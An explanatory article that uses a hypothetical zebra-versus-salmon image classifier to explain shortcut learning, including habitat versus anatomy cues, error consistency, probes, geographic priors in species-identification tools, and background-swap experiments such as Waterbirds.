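# Habitat and anatomy cues in a zebra and salmon image classifier, and why explanations confuse them

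## Two classifiers with the same score

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Developers train it instead of writing its rules by hand. They gather photographs that people have already labelled, the training set, and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers mostly match the labels. Then they try the program on a test set of photographs kept out of training. Its accuracy is the share of the test set that it labels correctly, and developers usually report and compare this one figure.

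The classifier in this teaching example labels each image as zebra or salmon. A cue is any property of an image that helps predict the label. Anatomy cues belong to the animal's body, such as a zebra's stripes and four legs or a salmon's scales and fins. Habitat cues belong to its surroundings, which are mostly grassland in photographs of zebras and water in photographs of salmon. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train and compare classifiers, has a category for coho salmon, but nobody appears to have published an experiment on exactly these two animals. Measured results come from comparable pairs, such as wolves and huskies or land birds and water birds.

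A classifier can label many pictures correctly from the habitat alone. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) calls dependence on the background the best documented shortcut in natural images. It cites a model that received only eight background pixels from each picture in PlantVillage, a collection of leaf photographs, and named the right category 49% of the time, compared with 2.6% for guessing. Background cues are even more useful when there are few labels. *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* (2026) compared classifiers with ten labels and with a thousand, and found that grass or sky was often enough to identify a car or an aeroplane among ten categories, while classifiers with a thousand needed wheels and wings. The evidence is only suggestive, because it is a small set of heat maps (pictures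 marking the image regions that an explanation method scores as important). Still, with two labels, almost any regular difference between the two sets of photographs is enough to tell them apart.

### One thousand photographs

Suppose the test set holds 1,000 photographs, 500 of each animal. Ten of the zebras are standing in water, and ten of the salmon are out of it, in an angler's hands or on a fishmonger's slab. These twenty are conflict images, in which habitat points to one label and anatomy to the other. Another twenty photographs show animals in their usual habitat, but tall grass hides the bodies of ten zebras and foam hides the bodies of ten salmon.

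One classifier follows a habitat rule: water means salmon, no water means zebra. Another follows an anatomy rule and ignores the surroundings. To keep the sums simple, let the anatomy rule answer wrongly whenever it has no body to go on. (If it guessed, it would get about half of those photographs right, and it would take forty hidden bodies to bring it down to the same score.)

| Photographs | Number | Habitat rule | Anatomy rule |
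|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra on land, body visible | 480 | right | right |
| Salmon in water, body visible | 480 | right | right |
| Zebra in water, body visible | 10 | wrong | right |
| Salmon out of water, body visible | 10 | wrong | right |
| Zebra on land, body hidden | 10 | right | wrong |
| Salmon in water, body hidden | 10 | right | wrong |
| Total right | 1,000 | 980 | 980 |

Both classifiers score 98%. They give the same answer on 960 photographs and different answers on 40. Because there are only two labels, exactly one classifier is right on each of those 40. Each classifier makes 20 mistakes, and its accuracy doesn't depend on which photographs it gets wrong.

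The two classifiers can be told apart by testing them on the same thousand animals, including those whose bodies are hidden, with every zebra in water and every salmon out of it. The habitat rule now scores 0%, while the anatomy rule still scores 98%. If we instead flipped the habitat in each photograph, the twenty conflict images would return to normal surroundings, and the habitat rule would get those right and score 2%.

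Comparing the two lists of mistakes recovers some of what accuracy throws away. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure for this, error consistency, written κ. It starts from the share of images on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, and discounts the overlap that two unrelated classifiers with the same accuracies would show by luck:

κ = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

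The two rules have an observed overlap of 0.96 and an expected overlap of 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.9608. That makes κ about −0.02, effectively zero, whereas two copies of the habitat rule would score 1. When the same researchers compared people with convolutional networks (image networks that apply the same small filters at every position in the picture), κ was close to zero on line drawings and on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. *LAION-C* (2025) reports somewhat higher values for newer models, between 0.15 and 0.45. A low κ is good evidence that two systems work differently, but it does not identify the cue that either one uses.

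### How a small test misses the difference

Conflict images are rare enough, at twenty in a thousand, that a small test can easily miss them. Suppose 2% of all photographs of this kind are conflict images, and a tester collects 100 fresh photographs at random. The chance that none of them is a conflict image is 0.98^100, or about 13%. (For 100 photographs drawn from the original thousand without repeats, it is about 12%.) The habitat rule makes no mistakes on a sample with no conflict images. The chance of at most one conflict image is about 40%, and a single error in a hundred would hardly make anyone suspicious. The tester needs 149 photographs to have a 95% chance of including at least one conflict image.

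Error consistency (κ) does not make up for a test this small. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, calculated how much κ varies by chance and found that its 95% confidence interval is still about 0.2 wide with 400 images. The problem is worst for classifiers that are nearly always right, because κ then depends on only a few errors. If only one classifier is perfect, κ is zero regardless of the other's errors, and if both are perfect, κ is undefined. A tester whose hundred photographs include no conflict image would learn nothing from κ about the habitat rule.

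The size of the test set is only part of the problem, though. The two classifiers still score the same on the full set, which contains all twenty conflict images. Adding photographs helps only if someone examines the conflict images separately.

### Reliance and encoding

We want to know a classifier's rationale, the cue or combination of cues that its answer depends on. A third classifier could combine the two cues, using the body when it is visible and the habitat when it is not, and it would get all 1,000 photographs right. If every zebra were in water and every salmon on land, its accuracy would drop to 98%, because it would misclassify the same twenty photographs with hidden bodies that the anatomy rule gets wrong.

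A classifier relies on a cue if changing only that cue would change its answer or score. Take a photograph of a zebra on grass, replace the grass with a river, leave every pixel of the zebra alone, and see whether the answer moves. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, put the same idea formally. A classifier f uses a property M of its input O if

P(f(O) | do(M = m₁)) ≠ P(f(O) | do(M = m₂))

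for some pair of values m₁ and m₂. The "do" means that an experimenter sets the property instead of waiting for it to turn up. The difference is large in the zebra and salmon set. Of the 500 photographs with water in them, the anatomy rule labels 480 as salmon, so anyone who only watched its answers would find them tied closely to water. Yet adding or removing water never alters a single one.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tests a classifier's reliance on cues by making two versions of each picture. One keeps the object and fills in everything else with the average background colour of the data. The other keeps only the suspected shortcut, for instance the background scene, and paints over the object. The painted area must not follow the object's outline, because a salmon-shaped hole in a picture of a river would still show the shape of a salmon. These tests show whether a cue is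 enough by itself to produce the right answer. A classifier may answer correctly on both versions, and then only a conflict image, in which the cues disagree, shows which one determines its answer.

Encoding a cue is a weaker property than relying on it. A network encodes a cue if an observer can read the cue from the network's internal activity, whether or not the network's answer depends on it. Researchers usually test for encoding with a concept probe, a small model trained to read a named concept, such as water, from that activity. People can easily mistake a successful probe for proof that the network uses the concept.

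Su and Zhang give a short proof that the inference fails, using a network whose internal activity consists of two numbers. The first records the property M exactly, the second is unrelated to M, and the answer depends only on whether the second is positive or negative. A probe can read M perfectly, but changing M never affects the answer. In the zebra and salmon classifier, the first number would track water and the second stripes. The mistake is even easier to make with real photographs, because water and stripes are related in them. A probe that received only the anatomy rule's final answer, and guessed "water" whenever that answer was salmon, would be right on 960 of the 1,000 test photographs.

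A failed probe is no safer as evidence than a successful one. Su and Zhang use "encoding" for information that is present at all, and "decodability" for what a particular kind of probe can recover. In their example, a network stores only the square of a number, so a probe can recover the number's size but not whether it was positive or negative. In less extreme cases, which are more common, the information is present but a simple probe is too weak to extract it, or the experimenter has too few examples to detect it.

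In practice, networks also encode properties that they do not rely on. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated pictures of simple objects, each with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and trained networks to name one of the three properties while the other two varied independently of it. They then trained probes to recover the properties from the networks' upper layers. The properties that the task did not need were harder to recover than before training, but the probes still recovered them more often than chance. Colour could be recovered perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained network, even though such a network has no meaningful rationale.

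Neuroscientists met the same problem earlier. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on human vision in which researchers could read an object's category from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. The paper recommends the test used in the definition of reliance, which is to remove or change the information and see whether behaviour changes as expected.

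### Four kinds of decision rule

The habitat rule belongs to a wider family. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sort decision rules, which map images to labels, into four sets, each inside the one before.

1. The widest set contains every possible rule, including useless ones. "Answer zebra if the photograph contains a dark pixel" is a rule, but it would call nearly everything a zebra.
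2. Inside it are the rules that work on the training photographs. Some of these merely memorise. A program that stored every training picture with its label would be perfect on those pictures and helpless on a new one, a failure that researchers call overfitting.
3. A smaller set also works on new photographs drawn in the same way as the training ones. The habitat rule gets this far.
4. The innermost set holds the intended solution, which goes on working when the photographs differ systematically from the training ones.

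A shortcut is a rule that scores well on data like the training data but fails when the usual correlations change. The link between water and salmon is a spurious correlation, because it holds in the collected photographs but may not hold where people use the classifier. Geirhos and colleagues describe a case similar to the zebra one, in which a network recognises cows on grassland but fails on a cow at the beach.

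A weakness of this definition is that somebody has to decide what the intended solution is, which Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge is subjective. If the classifier only has to sort pictures from one river survey and one savannah survey, and the cameras never move, it may never receive a photograph on which the habitat rule fails. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) offers a formal definition and a taxonomy meant to unify the field's vocabulary, but *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still reports no single definition in general use. Some researchers define a shortcut by its failure on changed data, as above, and others by its failure under tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the image.

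Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the taxonomy with a small experiment. They trained a network of three fully connected layers, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A classifier could solve this task in at least three ways, using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when they broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned position.

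Nothing in the training pictures made that wrong. *Shortcuts*, a plain-language account in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, explains that shape and position were equally valid solutions to the task as set. People expect the network to use shape because they classify by shape themselves. The network's design also matters, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken this particular shortcut. Why training settles on one workable rule over another is a separate question with its own evidence.

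### Why a test on similar photographs cannot decide

An in-distribution test uses new images drawn in the same way as the training images, while an out-of-distribution test uses images that differ from them systematically. Let c be the share of photographs in which the habitat belongs to the other animal, and h the share in which the body is hidden. The habitat rule's accuracy is 1 − c and the anatomy rule's is 1 − h, so they tie whenever c equals h. In the example, c and h are both 2%. An in-distribution test keeps c and h at their training values, so making it ten times larger estimates them more precisely but doesn't break the tie. An out-of-distribution test that puts every zebra in water and every salmon on land raises c to 100% and leaves h unchanged, so the habitat rule's accuracy falls to 0% while the anatomy rule's stays at 98%.

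Real networks with equal scores can also differ greatly. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training. Their accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

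The copies also disagreed more on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. On average, two copies gave different answers on 50.9% of those pictures, against 24.5% for ordinary photographs of the same categories. Some of that increase is expected, because the networks were mostly wrong on ObjectNet and two wrong answers can differ. Neither result identifies a cue, and pixelation has nothing to do with habitat. But D'Amour and colleagues do show that running one training procedure repeatedly on the same data can produce classifiers that score about the same on the usual test and behave differently elsewhere. They call such a procedure underspecified.

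They also describe tests that go beyond a single average, all of which apply to the zebras. A shifted evaluation changes the whole test set, for example by moving every zebra into water. A contrastive evaluation changes one photograph at a time and compares the answers before and after, which comes closest to the definition of reliance. A stratified evaluation scores chosen groups of unchanged photographs separately. On the twenty conflict images alone, the habitat rule gets none right and the anatomy rule gets all twenty.

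That last test slightly qualifies the claim of Geirhos and colleagues that nobody can tell the rules apart on in-distribution data. Overall accuracy is the same for both rules, but testing the conflict images separately can distinguish them, provided that the collection contains a few such images and somebody recorded the habitat as well as the animal. Most collections of labelled photographs do not record the habitat. In the stars and moons dataset, position and shape agreed in every picture, so the experimenters had to make new pictures to tell the rules apart.

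## The view that habitat is fair evidence

A classifier need not ignore rivers just because the habitat rule fails on a zebra standing in one. Salmon live in water and zebras live on land, and Geirhos and colleagues trace many shortcuts to natural relationships like this one. They also describe a shortcut with no such basis. A network for detecting pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and could score reasonably well by using how common pneumonia was there. Pneumonia doesn't cause a metal token to appear on a scan, whereas salmon live in water because they can't survive long outside it.

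Accuracy is another argument for using habitat. If a classifier receives only photographs like its training photographs, the best possible rule using body and habitat is at least as accurate as the best rule using the body alone, because it can ignore the habitat. The combined classifier was more accurate than both single-cue rules because it used habitat only when the body was hidden. But this guarantee covers only the best possible rule, and a classifier that misjudges how closely animal and habitat are linked can be less accurate with habitat than without it.

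### People use the setting too

*The Effect of Consistency on Short-Term Memory for Scenes* reviews psychology experiments on how scenes affect object recognition. In the early 1970s, Biederman and colleagues found that people identified objects more easily in a coherent scene than in a scrambled one. Later experimenters compared objects in scenes where they belong with objects in scenes where they don't. In one experiment, participants saw a colour picture for 80 milliseconds, then a masking image, and then had to name what they had seen. Across these studies, people were faster and more accurate when the object suited its setting.

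*The roles of scene priming and location priming in object-scene consistency effects* tested whether a familiar scene helps people recognise objects merely by helping them look in the right place. Objects appeared either always in one location or in several. Participants again recognised objects more accurately and quickly in fitting scenes, but the experimenters found no significant evidence that knowing the location changed the size of this advantage. They suggest that the advantage may come from the relation in meaning between object and background.

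The early studies used line drawings and made participants choose between given answers. Markov and Võ (2025) report in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects* that later researchers criticised this method and had difficulty replicating the effect. Human vision is also a poor precedent for the pure habitat rule. People respond faster when an object appears where they expect it, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that removing the context affects people's answers much less than it affects a network's. People behave more like the combined classifier than like either single-cue rule.

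### Weighing water against stripes

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine the two cues. It multiplies the odds before seeing the photograph by a ratio for each piece of evidence:

odds of salmon to zebra = P(salmon)/P(zebra) × P(water | salmon)/P(water | zebra) × P(body | salmon)/P(body | zebra)

In the thousand photographs, 490 of the 500 salmon are in water, and so are 10 of the 500 zebras. Water is therefore 49 times as likely with a salmon as with a zebra. Suppose a photograph shows water and a blurred body that looks somewhat like a zebra, and such a blur is 20 times as likely with a zebra as with a salmon. The two animals are equally common, so the odds are 1 × 49 × 1/20, or 2.45 to 1 in favour of salmon, which is a probability of about 71%. If the body is clear and favours zebra by 1,000 to 1, the odds are 1,000 to 49 in favour of zebra, or about 95%.

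The calculation assumes equal priors, meaning that zebras and salmon are equally common, which is true of the test set by construction. It also assumes that the cues are independent once we know the animal, so that the presence of water gives no further information about how the body will look. This is doubtful, since a river hides a zebra's legs and foam hides a salmon, and every animal in the table whose body is hidden is in its usual habitat. The exact percentages matter less than how the answer changes with the quality of the view.

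When the body is blurred, "salmon" is the better answer. About 71 of every 100 such photographs show salmon, so a classifier that always answers "salmon" makes about 29 mistakes, while one that always answers "zebra" makes about 71. The first classifier still gets every zebra in the water wrong, so a misclassified zebra in a river is not enough to prove that a classifier handled its evidence badly. The same reasoning does not justify the habitat rule for the clear photograph, because the rule still answers "salmon" when the odds favour zebra by about 20 to 1.

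### Systems that add location on purpose

Developers of species identification software often supply the location deliberately. Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019), in *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, give the example of the European toad and the spiny toad, which look alike but live in different parts of Europe. Their system trains one model on photographs and another on where and when people have recorded each species, then multiplies the results:

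P(y | I, x) ∝ P(y | I) × P(y | x)

Here y is the species, I is the image, and x is the place and date. The second factor is a geographic prior, an estimate of which species to expect before looking at the picture. *Geo-Aware Networks for Fine-Grained Recognition* (2019) uses the same kind of multiplication, and suggests that for a photograph from a zoo, the software might offer only species already recorded there.

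The formula makes the same two assumptions as the zebra calculation. Mac Aodha and colleagues concede that a photograph's background may reveal the location, but proceed as if it did not. The system may therefore count habitat twice. Suppose the image classifier already treats the water as evidence for salmon at 49 to 1, and a prior for "riverbank" adds the same 49 to 1 again. The odds of salmon for a clear zebra are then 49 × 49 to 1,000, or 2.4 to 1, and the system labels it a salmon with 71% confidence.

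Adding location has produced large gains in practice. On a 2018 collection of volunteers' photographs covering 8,142 species, Mac Aodha and colleagues raised accuracy from 60.2% to 72.7%, and on the 2017 collection from 63.3% to 69.6%. A stronger image classifier that used larger pictures still improved from 66.2% to 77.5%. On a hundred everyday categories such as "ipod", location raised accuracy only from 50.2% to 50.7%, as expected for things with no native range. *RANGE* (2025) tested several newer ways of representing location on the 2018 collection, and all of them improved on the 66.1% that an image classifier scored alone.

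A poor prior lowers accuracy, however. Cole, Van Horn and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial Implicit Neural Representations for Global-Scale Species Mapping*, estimated the ranges of 47,375 species and used them to adjust an image classifier's answers on 282,974 photographs. Their best range model raised accuracy by 6.8 percentage points. Coordinates alone added up to 6.6 points and environmental data alone up to 6.7, so the two seem to carry much the same information. But simple statistical models trained on the same kinds of data lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 5.6 points.

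That research led to a widely used system, the Geomodel, introduced in September 2023 by iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post and identify wildlife photographs. The Geomodel predicts which species to expect at a location from past observations and an elevation map. iNaturalist reported that its first suggestion was right 75% of the time from the picture alone, 83% when weighted by a grid of past sightings, and 87% when weighted by the Geomodel. *What does "Expected Nearby" mean?* explains that the site by default shows only similar-looking species that the Geomodel expects nearby, unless there are none. This filter keeps the correct species 94% of the time.

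The designers knew the risk in the other six. In iNaturalist's *Better use of location in Computer Vision suggestions*, staff wrote that demoting species with no nearby sightings improved predictions on average. They said they had held off because location might not help in a garden of ornamental plants or a remote place with little data. iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species!*, from October 2024, reported average accuracy of 90.7% on a newer sample of observations. The site updated its vision model and Geomodel together in May 2026. In July 2026, it released another vision model and moved its phone app to a simplified form of version 2.30.

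Google's *SpeciesNet*, which identifies animals in pictures from motion-triggered cameras, separates anatomy from location more fully. By default it finds the animal, crops the picture tightly around it, and classifies the crop. It then applies a rule about which species occur in the country where the picture was taken, if the user has supplied one. Without a country, it might label an animal photographed in England "kangaroo". If the rule excludes a species, SpeciesNet replaces it with a broader group but keeps the original classification in its output so users can check it. Cropping also removes most of the background, which leaves little habitat to be counted once in the picture and again through the country rule.

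Telling a model where a picture was taken does not ensure that it will use the location well. *New study maps where AI species identification fails* (Kyoseva, 2026) describes a general-purpose AI model that identified a small marsupial as a mammal unknown in Colombia, although it had been told that the picture came from there. The study behind the article also gave GPT-5.2, now an older OpenAI model, 10,000 photographs of Colombian vertebrates and the name of the country. The model had to name a species for each photograph and was right 9.5% of the time. Without a reported comparison in which the country was withheld, this figure doesn't show how much the location helped. The study recommends checking the model's suggestions against known ranges as a separate step.

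### When the habitat cue becomes spurious

If the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", as Geirhos and colleagues put it, no cue is spurious in itself, and water is a bad reason to answer "salmon" only in relation to some use of the answer. This seems right, but people choose only where and why to use a classifier. Whether the habitat cue still works for that use is a matter of fact. The cue becomes spurious if the link between animal and habitat changes so much that the classifier gives habitat the wrong weight, or if somebody wants to use the answers to study that link.

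The change in the link can be small. The figure of 49 came from a collection in which 2% of zebras were in water. Suppose the classifier moves to other reserves where zebras go into rivers more often, and everything else stays the same. The correct answers for a photograph with water in it are then:

| Zebra photographs with water | Water favours salmon by | Blurred body | Clear body |
|---|---|---|---|
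| 2% | 49 to 1 | salmon, 71% | zebra, 95% |
| 5% | 19.6 to 1 | zebra, just over 50% | zebra, 98% |
| 50% | 1.96 to 1 | zebra, 91% | zebra, 99.8% |

A classifier that still weighs water at 49 to 1 in favor of salmon keeps labeling the blurred body "salmon." In the last reserve, it mislabels 91% of these photographs. It labels clear bodies correctly in every reserve, so the old weighting causes errors only when the view is poor.

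The link between species and habitat in photographs also depends on who takes them, so it can change even if the animals' behaviour doesn't. A commenter on iNaturalist's announcement argued that the Geomodel's maps show where users are likely to observe a species, which may differ from where it lives. Mac Aodha and colleagues acknowledge such biases in volunteers' records, but think they may not matter much if the test photographs are biased in the same way. That condition no longer holds once different people take the photographs.

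The cue can become spurious when the model is used for a different purpose, even if the photographs stay the same. Another commenter noticed that the Geomodel predicted *Protea cynaroides*, a South African plant, in California and Australia. Scott Loarie of iNaturalist replied that the training data included captive and cultivated records because the model's main purpose was to improve suggestions, and people ask about garden plants. He agreed that using only wild records would make more sense for studying natural distributions. A prediction that helps a gardener in California would be misleading on a map of the plant's native range.

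iNaturalist has also used the model to look for records that do *not* fit. It ranked 2.1 million dragonfly observations by how unusual their locations were and sent the top 223 to an expert, who found that 197 were misidentified. Among hoverflies, 267 of the 365 most unusual records were wrong. In the comments on iNaturalist's *Using the Geomodel to Highlight Unusual Observations*, a user who had looked at the top twenty in Alaska thought that 90% were probably errors and two were possibly interesting discoveries. Location was evidently good evidence in all three cases. But the remaining 26 dragonfly records included a slaty skimmer in Colorado, outside its known range, and somebody tracking the spread of a species wants exactly those records. A classifier that let location overrule the body could rename them before anyone saw them.

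The problem is worst when the researcher is studying habitat. Bent, Houliston and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis*, warn that a classifier may separate groups of birds by their background, and that such failures can distort estimates of where animals live and which habitats they use. Suppose a survey measures how often zebras enter rivers, and 2% of its zebra photographs show them in water. The habitat rule would label 98% of the photographs correctly but find no zebras in water, and it would still find none if the true figure were 50%.

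People can reason in the same circular way. A third commenter on the Geomodel described three kinds of tree frog in California that, in the commenter's view, nobody can reliably tell apart by their bodies, although nearly all the identifications on the site agree with a published range map. If the observers took their identifications from the map, their records are not evidence that the map is right.

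## The view that a classifier must recognise the animal itself

A survey of how often zebras enter rivers needs a classifier whose answer doesn't depend on the river. Many researchers think classifiers in general should give the same answer when only the background changes, because a label such as "zebra" names an animal. The habitat rule doesn't meet this requirement, and the combined classifier meets it only when the body is visible.

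*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) turns this view into a distinction between core and spurious features. Core features are always part of the labelled object, while spurious features tend to appear with it but are not part of it. Mountains are therefore core for the labels "valley" and "volcano" but spurious for "Alpine ibex" and "marmot". By this definition, water is a spurious cue for salmon even though salmon live in it. To apply the definition to ImageNet, the researchers took the five internal features of one network that best predicted each of the 1,000 categories, and asked paid workers whether each feature showed the object or something else. The workers judged 630 of the 5,000 features spurious, and 357 categories had at least one spurious feature.

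Few researchers hold the strictest version of this view. Singla and colleagues concede that a bright flame can hide a matchstick and still be good evidence of one, so their training method lets a classifier use the surroundings when the object's own features are missing. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, call a spurious feature harmful only if it can produce the label when the object is absent. But they all agree that a test has to separate the object from its usual surroundings.

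### The same animals in front of new cameras

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave three photographs of cows to a commercial labelling service. It labelled an animal in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow".

Their main experiment used camera traps, which take a picture when heat or movement triggers them. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shot. The researchers used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, covering 15 kinds of animal. They trained a network on pictures taken on even-numbered days at ten locations, then tested it on pictures taken on odd-numbered days at the same locations and on pictures from nine new ones. It mislabelled 19.06% of the pictures from familiar locations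 and 41.04% of those from new ones.

If the background caused the whole difference, cropping the pictures tightly around the animals should remove most of it. Cropping reduced the gap from 22 percentage points to about 11, but the error was still 19.56% at new locations, compared with 8.14% at familiar ones. Using all the cropped training pictures from the ten locations instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy at new locations only from 80.6% to 83.4%.

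Even the smaller gap does not measure the background's effect alone. Cropping also makes the animal fill more of the network's input, so its body is easier to recognise. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) reports a similar benefit on ObjectNet, where supplying only the box around the object improved accuracy by roughly 20–30%. A new location also changes the camera, the angle and the light. Some of the remaining errors concerned the animal's body, such as labelling one bobcat a cat and another, in an unfamiliar pose, a raccoon. The experiment is strong evidence that a test at familiar locations overstates how well a classifier will do elsewhere, but much weaker evidence that the classifier relies on habitat.

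In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) attribute classifiers' poorer performance in new regions to both new backgrounds and new species. They recommend finding the animal before classifying it, as SpeciesNet now does. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the 2018 pictures, pairing them with others from the Serengeti to test how well recognition transfers between continents.

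The role of the background is easier to see in a system that identifies individual zebras. *HotSpotter* (2025) describes software that does this by matching small patches of pattern between photographs. The paper examines 34 searches for Grevy's zebras in which the right animal did not come first. In 13 of them, the software had matched the scenery. In one case, it matched photographs of two different zebras at points on their shared background. This is direct evidence that the software used the background as a cue, although telling one zebra from another is a different task from telling zebras from salmon.

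### Exchanging the background

Experimenters can edit a photograph to change the background while keeping the same animal. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped many of ImageNet's categories into nine classes, such as dog, bird, insect and fish. None of the nine includes zebras. Each class had 5,045 training images and 450 test images. They cut the objects out with a standard program and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. To make pictures with no object, they covered the box around the object with black or with a repeated strip of the surrounding scene.

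Networks trained only on these empty backgrounds reached about 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) later found that the background alone was enough to classify 45.23% of ImageNet images, even with the full set of categories. That figure is based on the best zoom for each image, so a classifier that had to choose the zoom itself might do worse.

These results show that backgrounds contain useful information, but a classifier might still ignore it when the object is visible. To test this, Xiao and colleagues compared objects on backgrounds from their own class with objects on backgrounds from a random class. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 models, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other on only the nine classes.

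| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on another background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |

The middle row matters because cutting and pasting an object lowers accuracy even when the kind of background stays the same. For the network trained on ImageNet, accuracy falls by 19.9 points between the unedited images and the random backgrounds. Moving the object to another background of the *same* class accounts for 13.9 of those points, and changing the kind of background accounts for the other 6.0. For the other network, the total fall is almost the same, at 20.7 points, but 14.3 of them come from the kind of background. Without the middle row, the two networks would seem to depend on the background about equally. Across all the networks, changing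 the kind of background lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and by 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes.

Xiao and colleagues list several artefacts that editing can add. A cut-out may have rough edges or keep a rim of its old background, such as water around a fish. A black box hides the object but still reveals its size. A network trained only on cut-out objects scored about 23% on the background-only images, probably because it could use the size of the missing object. *Time for a Background Check!* (2020) points out that ImageNet's boxes sometimes miss part of the subject, so a few ants may remain in a picture meant to have none. Xiao and colleagues removed such leftovers from their test set by hand. They also avoided software that generates a replacement background, because it might fill a gap in a flower with an insect.

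For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the classifier give the background's class instead of the object's. Each object was tested against many backgrounds and one success was enough, so this figure is a worst case, not the rate at which a random change of scene fools the classifier. The most misleading insect background made a network classify up to 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. More accurate networks were better at classifying images from backgrounds alone, yet misleading backgrounds affected them less. Large pretrained models need to be tested separately.

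### Birds on land and water

The best-known test of this kind uses two labels and two habitats, much like the zebra and salmon example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it from an existing collection of bird photographs with hand-marked outlines. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and the rest "landbird". They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto either a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appeared against the matching background and 5% against the other.

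The Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images, only 56 of which show waterbirds on land. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists 5,794 images in the test set. There, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so the rare combinations of bird and background have enough images for a reliable estimate of accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy, they weight the four combinations by their shares of the training set. They also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the four.

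A ResNet-50 with standard training scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. Its average was only 2.3 percentage points above that of a pure habitat rule, which with the same weighting would score 95% on average and 0% on the worst group. When the researchers stopped standard training after one pass through the data, the network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, close to the habitat rule's scores.

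The fully trained network labelled all its training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but it had not learned a rule that worked reliably on new pictures of that kind. Sagawa and colleagues considerably raised accuracy on the worst-performing group with a different training method.

Rough edges cannot easily explain the low worst-group accuracy, because the birds on matching backgrounds are cut-outs too. The rarity of waterbirds is a more serious complication. If 56 pictures are 5% of the waterbirds, the training set contains about 1,100 waterbirds, which is less than a quarter of the set. A network that defaulted to "landbird" in unclear cases would do badly on waterbirds on land even if the forest had little effect on its answers. A cleaner way to measure reliance on the background would be to show the network the same bird on both backgrounds and count how often the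 answer changed.

### What photographs of zebras and salmon contain

These tests assume that the experimenter knows which cue to change. For salmon the obvious choice is water, but photographs of salmon often also show the fingers of the person holding the fish. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that scores small patches of an image separately and averages the scores, so the contribution of each patch can be calculated exactly. The patches that counted most towards "tench", a large freshwater fish, often showed human fingers against a greenish background. Anglers often pose for photographs holding their tench, so fingers predict the label well.

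ImageNet's salmon may have the same problem. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) asked experts to check 50 photographs from each of its 269 wild animal categories for *Bugs in the Data*. For some fish, scenes of people fishing greatly outnumbered pictures of the fish in their natural surroundings. People appeared in 154 of the 250 photographs (61.6%) of tench, barracouta, coho salmon, sturgeon and gar. The share works out at about 8% for the other eleven fish categories, and it was 6.3% for mammals. Fish photographs do not generally include people. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) found human faces in 17% of all ImageNet photographs but in only 0.1% of those of the rock beauty, a saltwater fish.

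The 61.6% covers five categories together, so the share for coho salmon alone could be higher or lower. Luccioni and Rolnick also didn't count hands, boats and water separately, so the published counts don't show whether hands or boats are more common than water in photographs of coho salmon. An angler holding a salmon on a riverbank may have all three nearby. The counts do suggest that the thousand photographs in the teaching example, where 490 of the 500 salmon are in water, don't represent ImageNet well.

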